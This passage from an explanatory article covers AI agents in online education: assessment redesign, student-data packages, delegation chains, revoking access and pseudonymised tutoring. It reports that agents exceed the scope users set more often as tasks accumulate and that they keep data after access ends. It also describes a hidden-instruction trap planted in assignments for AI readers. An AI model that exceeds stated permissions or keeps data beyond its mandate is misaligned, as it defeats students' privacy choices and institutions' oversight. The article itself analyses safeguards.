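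Software can't easily apply the same test. A platform could use signatures to let any student's agent open pages and upload files but refuse its quiz answers, so disabled students wouldn't have to ask for an exception. But the platform still couldn't distinguish the upload of a dictated essay from the upload of a generated one.

Monitoring could also treat these students unfairly. Dictated text doesn't appear in the rhythm of ordinary typing, so a system that relies on typing patterns might mistake it for pasted text. Blackboard's November announcement doesn't mention dictation. A college should test the monitoring with students who use assistive technology before it treats an unusual record as suspicious.

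Traps for AI carry a similar risk. In The Straits Times' *Grappling with homework scams, US universities shun AI detectors*, the biology professor Timothy Paustian describes hiding an instruction in an assignment for any AI to mention the color orange. It caught 60 of 350 students. Current models ignore such instructions, so the trap is now much less useful, but a blind student's screen reader might still read the line aloud, and she could follow it in good faith and appear to have used AI.

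Moving every test to a classroom would avoid some of these problems, but California Virtual Campus warns that in-person supervision would be hardest on working adults, students with disabilities and people who depend on online courses. Mills notes that 57 percent of course offerings at California's community colleges were fully online in 2023.

### Changing what students are asked to do

Both Blackboard and Instructure recommend redesigning assessment. The strongest reason to do so is that it also addresses chatbots, which need no access to Canvas. Spitalniak (2026) reports in *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says* that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology committee wants faculty to be able to change their courses without year-long reviews.

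Some changes give students less reason to cheat. In an online statistics class at the City University of New York, students earned part of their participation grade by naming the clearest and "muddiest" concept in each unit and explaining why. Because they got credit for admitting confusion, they had little to gain from a perfect answer. Other changes make it harder for an agent to do a student's work. Kathryn Kysar, who teaches at a community college, requires in-person midterms and finals in some classes. Marina Aminy, who directs California Virtual Campus, suggests offering a classroom exam on several days so that students can fit it around work.

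Mills has a good objection to relying on more engaging assignments. Students who tell an agent to do all their homework may never read an assignment, so they won't find out it's interesting. Mills also thinks an agent could complete much of her own online writing course, even though the course gives students choices and asks about their personal experience.

Yao would collect different kinds of evidence for different parts of a course. In first-year writing, a student might do some work without AI, then use AI feedback on an essay and explain which suggestions she rejected. If she submits a polished essay but seems not to understand her sources, the teacher should check with her, perhaps in a conversation, before accusing her of anything. Checking first protects honest students better than relying on a detector's score, and it can reveal a gap in learning whether or not an agent caused it.

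Yao also audited the public AI guidance of 30 universities and found that it explained which AI tools students may use more clearly than what students must still demonstrate themselves. Four language models scored the guidance, with no human scores for comparison, so the exact results are tentative. The pattern is still plausible because a rule against agents is much quicker to write than a new assessment.

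Conversations also take a lot of time. A teacher who spoke to each of 120 students for ten minutes would spend 20 hours, not counting marking. Yao suggests keeping demands light for low-stakes work and using more secure checks, such as oral defenses with a sample of students, when a grade matters a lot.

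## How can permission stay limited across several agents and over time?

Suppose a teacher connects an agent to her course in September and asks it to watch for students who are falling behind. An OAuth grant limits what the agent can request from Canvas, but not what happens to the data afterward. The agent may pass a list of struggling students to a second agent that writes messages. It may keep the list after the course ends in December, or go on checking grades after the teacher leaves the school.

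Permission is harder to limit when agents keep working between conversations. THE Journal's *OpenAI Intros Dots, AI Agents that Continue Working Between User Conversations* (2026) describes Dots, which run on their own cloud computers and use the applications their owner connects. Disconnecting an application stops new access, but it doesn't delete the information the Dot has already obtained. Users currently can't inspect or edit a Dot's individual memories. They can delete the whole Dot, but the files and conversations it created remain. If the teacher used a Dot and disconnected it from Canvas in December, its memory might still include which students failed the midterm.

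According to THE Journal, OpenAI also found in testing that scope violations increased as intervening tasks accumulated. By November, an agent may therefore be more likely to exceed a limit the teacher stated in September.

### A package of data for one task

1EdTech, the standards organization behind LTI, released *Principles of a Trusted portable learning context* for comment in July 2026. The paper proposes that a school give an agent a package of data about one learning situation, with enough information to act "and no more", instead of months of access to a system. Michael Feldstein, 1EdTech's chief strategy officer, compares this to how schools already share information with people. A counselor may need to know about a student's grades, finances and personal needs, while the student's tutor may only need to know which math concepts she finds hard.

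The package would reach an agent in five steps:

1. The agent states which student it is helping, in what situation and for what purpose, and what data it needs.
2. A new kind of service collects current data from the systems that hold it, such as the learning platform and the student records system.
3. The service applies the institution's policy and takes out whatever this agent may not have for this purpose.
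4. It releases the rest as a snapshot with a time limit.
5. Where the stakes justify the cost, it signs the snapshot, so that a recipient can verify who compiled it, from which sources, under which policy and when.

An assistant inside a single learning platform might not need the signature, but a decision about credentials involving two universities almost certainly would. The institution could run the service itself or use one run by a ministry or vendor.

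Much of this would be new for schools. According to 1EdTech, integrations today usually use one account for the whole institution, which gives the vendor "all the data" once installed and lets the vendor decide how much to take. The proposed service would instead check the actual user and purpose at each request.

1EdTech calls the policy filter "consent", although nobody has to agree to anything when it runs. It is closer to authorization, because software checks whether a request fits the institution's rules. The student's own preferences count only "where applicable".

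The paper is a non-binding draft. Neither the technical companion promised for later in 2026 nor any trial results seem to have appeared. 1EdTech says that the proposal builds on "early experimentation" at a hackathon but doesn't report what the participants found. Feldstein lists some basic questions as open, including what should happen when a tool requests more than the institution allows.

### Three agents and one exam

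In 1EdTech's main example, a student asks a planning agent to help her prepare for an assessment. The planning agent requests the package from her college, then passes the package and part of the job to a content agent. The content agent passes the package to a study-plan agent, which gives the student her plan.

1EdTech doesn't specify what data each agent needs. For a statistics exam, one reasonable division would be:

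| Data | Planning agent | Content agent | Study-plan agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam date | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exam topics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Course readings and practice questions | No | Yes | Only the ones selected |
| Coursework she has finished | Yes | No | No |
| Her quiz results by topic | No | No | Yes |
| Her extra time in exams | No | No | Yes |

The last three rows contain facts about the student herself, each needed by only one agent. If the college sends all three agents the same package, it makes nine disclosures about her when three would be enough. The content agent, whose task is to pick practice questions, would also receive the fact that she gets extra time in exams, which may hint at a disability.

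Yet 1EdTech's example gives all three the same package. Couper (2026), in *Trusted Portable Learning Context*, a set of slides by the organization's chief architect, claims that this involves "no over-sharing". Another slide shows a better design, in which one agent gets full details of a student's progress, another only general indicators, and a third only anonymous totals.

The college could apply that design to the exam by compiling one full record and giving each agent a filtered version. 1EdTech suggests keeping the full record for a short time so that the service doesn't have to query every source system three times. But forwarding the content agent's package would no longer be enough, because it would lack the quiz results that the study-plan agent needs. The study-plan agent would have to identify itself to the college to get its own version. 1EdTech argues that agents couldn't work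 together at scale if every handoff required fresh authorization from the source, and it leaves this conflict for others to resolve.

The package should also separate the college's facts from an agent's guesses. Suppose the planning agent sees two unfinished assignments and concludes that the student has a job. If it adds this to its notes, the study-plan agent may later read it as a fact and schedule no study in her evenings. If the package recorded the source of each item, the study-plan agent could see that this information did not come from the college.

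### When the student changes her mind

Suppose the college releases a signed package at 10:00, valid for 15 minutes, and the planning agent reads it immediately. At 10:05 the student decides she doesn't want agents to use her quiz results, and the college accepts this. From then on, the service leaves the results out of everything it releases. But the planning agent still has its copy, and 1EdTech's principles describe no way to recall it.

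If the planning agent forwards the package at 10:06, the signature will still be valid, because it confirms what the college released at 10:00 and under which policy. The content agent can't learn from it that the student has since changed her mind. Agents that respect the time limit could go on using her results until 10:15, and an agent that ignores the limit could keep them for years.

The college could instead require every agent to check that permission still holds before it uses the package or passes it on. The content agent would then get a refusal at 10:06. But neither this check nor deleting the package would change anything the agents had already produced. If the study-plan agent had finished at 10:04, its plan might tell the student to spend three evenings on confidence intervals, and anyone who read it could guess her weakest topic.

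1EdTech's time limits are better suited to handling outdated data than to getting data deleted. An agent that relies on old notes may not detect that an enrollment has ended or a credential has lapsed. To get data deleted, the college would need a list of every agent that received a copy, a way to notify each one, and contracts that require the companies behind them to delete it. It would still depend on those companies to comply.

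### Keeping names from the agent

Withdrawing permission matters less if an agent never learns whose data it has. *ITAS* (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, 2026) describes a tutoring system built on this idea. A graduate quantum computing course at Old Dominion University used the system for a semester. Several AI agents answered students' questions, and a separate agent told the instructor how the class was doing.

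Whenever a student paused a video, ran code or sent a chat message, the system recorded it under a pseudonym. It stored the information linking pseudonyms to names separately. When the instructor chose a lesson, an ordinary program ran a fixed set of queries about that lesson and gave the results to the agent. The agent couldn't write its own queries or access the names. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides trust this more than a prompt that tells the agent to keep names secret.

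The agent was still useful without names. It reported that a group of students had stopped watching one lecture around minute 42. The lecture covered systems of several qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) from minute 44, but all four exercises in that module were about single qubits. The instructor added exercises on the later material.

This was a very small pilot, with five students and an instructor who had also designed the system. The team didn't measure learning or test the system against prompt injection.

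The privacy protection also has gaps. The agent sees each student's actions in order, and Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides acknowledge that class totals would protect students better. In a class of five, an instructor might easily work out who "student 3" is. The agent can also read the first 300 characters of each chat message, so a student who mentioned her own name there would presumably reveal it, although Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides claim that the data the agent can reach never contained identifying information. They point out elsewhere that what a student asks or admits can identify her even without a name.

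Pseudonyms would suit some of the agents in the exam example. The study-plan agent could write a plan for "student 417" and let the college deliver it to the right person. A student could also withdraw more easily from a system like ITAS, because it gathers the agent's data afresh for each question. Once the university removed her records, later answers should no longer draw on them directly, but the system also reuses earlier exchanges from the same conversation, which might still contain her information.

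### Following permission down the chain

In *Overlaying Governance*, Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li (2026) describe a framework that maintains a live map of who has delegated authority to whom. Software consults the map whenever an agent makes a request. Each agent has its own identity and can act only on a user's behalf.

Applied to a course, the rule for opening a file would be

A = S ∩ D

where A is the set of agents that may open the file. S contains the agents with an active session in the part of the organization that the file belongs to. D contains every agent that someone can reach by following delegations from a person who may open the file herself.

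In the example at the start, the teacher could delegate to the first agent until the end of term, and that agent could delegate the messages to a second one. Both agents are then in D. When the term ends, the teacher's delegation expires and the path to both agents breaks, so they lose access at the same time, even if nobody remembers the second agent.

The same rule covers a teacher who leaves. Once the school removes her from the course, she can no longer open its files, so her delegations no longer count. An agent would keep its access only if someone else with access, such as a co-teacher, had also delegated to it. But if the agent opened a quiz for students every Friday, the quizzes would stop until a new teacher delegated the job to it.

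Ibrahim and Li also describe a limit on how many times agents may pass a delegation on. The exam example has two handoffs, from the planning agent to the content agent and from there to the study-plan agent. A limit of one would prevent the second. The planning agent could still delegate to each of the others directly, and then no agent would depend on the content agent to handle the student's data properly. A delegation can also require approval from several people. For exam accommodations, a college might require approval from both the student and the disability office.

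Each delegation in a chain should be narrower than the one before, but someone has to define "narrower". A student's quiz results in one course cover less of her work than a list of what she has finished in every course, but they reveal more about the work they cover. Neither is part of the other. Ibrahim and Li leave such rankings to people who know the field, so a school would have to decide which permission counts as narrower.

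Formal proofs and speed tests on large synthetic models of permissions support the framework. The paper's worked example is a group of coding assistants inside a company, and it reports no use in a school. The proofs concern the access rules, so they don't protect against a school forgetting to remove a teacher who has left. The software would still let her agents in while following the rules.

The design also assumes a central checkpoint that can intercept agents' actions. Schools don't have such a checkpoint for everything their teachers and students use. An undeclared agent in a student's browser would appear on the map as the student. An agent that loses access keeps whatever it has already read, so the framework has the same problem with copies as 1EdTech's package.

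### Can the institution make other agents obey?

A policy attached to a package doesn't force anyone to follow it. 1EdTech writes that the institution keeps control over disclosure even if the receiving agent is uncooperative. This is true of the first release, because the filter runs before any data leaves the college, but afterwards the planning agent can send its copy to anyone, with the policy still attached.

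The filter still helps because it leaves less data to misuse. If the college never discloses that the student gets extra time, the planning agent can't misuse that information. A record of each release can also help after a leak, because the college can check which companies had the leaked data, though neither the filter nor the record can get the data back.

A college could have much more control if it ran the agents itself and restricted their outside connections. The ITAS data stayed in a cloud environment that the university controlled. But this approach rules out many commercial assistants that students and teachers might prefer.

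Some data would never pass through the filter. 1EdTech's *Trusted Portable Learning Context*, a brief for institutions and policymakers, describes a hypothetical product sold directly to a teacher. She is asked to upload personal documents to prove her authority, and then her students' records, and nobody can later trace what she shared. The brief argues that the proposal prevents this because the product would send its requests to the school's system instead. But a teacher in a hurry could still upload a spreadsheet, so the school would have to make the official route easy and forbid direct uploads.

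### When the student and the college disagree

The proposal gives the institution the final decision, and a student may have good reasons to resent that. She might want her extra time kept private even though the college's policy allows agents to see it. The service could easily handle this by releasing only what both the policy and the student allow. 1EdTech allows such a rule but doesn't require it.

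A student may want to share more than the college allows, perhaps with an agent on her own phone, and that is harder to accommodate. 1EdTech expects that such agents will often have better information about a student's situation and goals than any institutional system, but it advises against designing the system around those agents "at the expense of institutional control".

In its brief, 1EdTech says that institutions have a duty to provide information as well as to protect it. An agent that has too little information may refuse to help, give generic advice or invent something, so a college that released almost nothing would also fail its students. 1EdTech adds that policies could treat different classes of agents differently instead of banning or allowing all personal agents. For example, a college might let a student's own agent see her exam dates and finished coursework but not messages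 other students wrote.

The college has a strong claim to decide which records it sends to an outside company, because it is accountable for them. Its claim is weaker for a student's own quiz results, which she can usually read on her screen and paste into any agent she likes. Refusing to release them would protect very little, and a pasted copy would have no expiry date or record of its source.

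### What live checks cost

Couper argues that having each agent gather its own data is too expensive. He cites a 2026 study by Bai and colleagues in which the average agentic task used 4.2 million tokens (here, the units of text a model processes), compared with 3,400 for a chat exchange. This is a good reason to worry about cost, but the comparison doesn't measure how much a shared package would save.

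Sharing compiled data among agents reduces the work for the source systems. Suppose a college has 10,000 students, and each has four agents that need data ten times a day. If every agent gathered its own data, the source systems would have to support 400,000 compilations a day. If the four agents could always share one compilation, the number would fall to 100,000. But if each agent also had to check that permission still held, the service would have to answer 400,000 checks a day, though each would presumably take much less work than a compilation.

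The college could save more by letting agents use each package for longer, but a withdrawal would then take effect later. In the exam example, a package valid for a day would have let agents use the student's quiz results until 10:00 the next morning.

Live checks also make every agent depend on the service. If it failed the night before an exam, the agents would have to stop or carry on without checking. Such failures can happen during finals, as the Canvas outage in May showed. One compromise would be to let agents use stored copies of exam dates and readings during an outage, but no information about the student until the service returned.

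1EdTech proposes caching and limits on how often each agent can send requests, which would ease the load on the service but wouldn't make it less attractive to criminals. The service could reach data from the learning platform, student records and assessment systems, so one stolen session might expose more than the one that gave access to Canvas. A college that built such a service would need at least the repeated logins that Instructure introduced after its breach.
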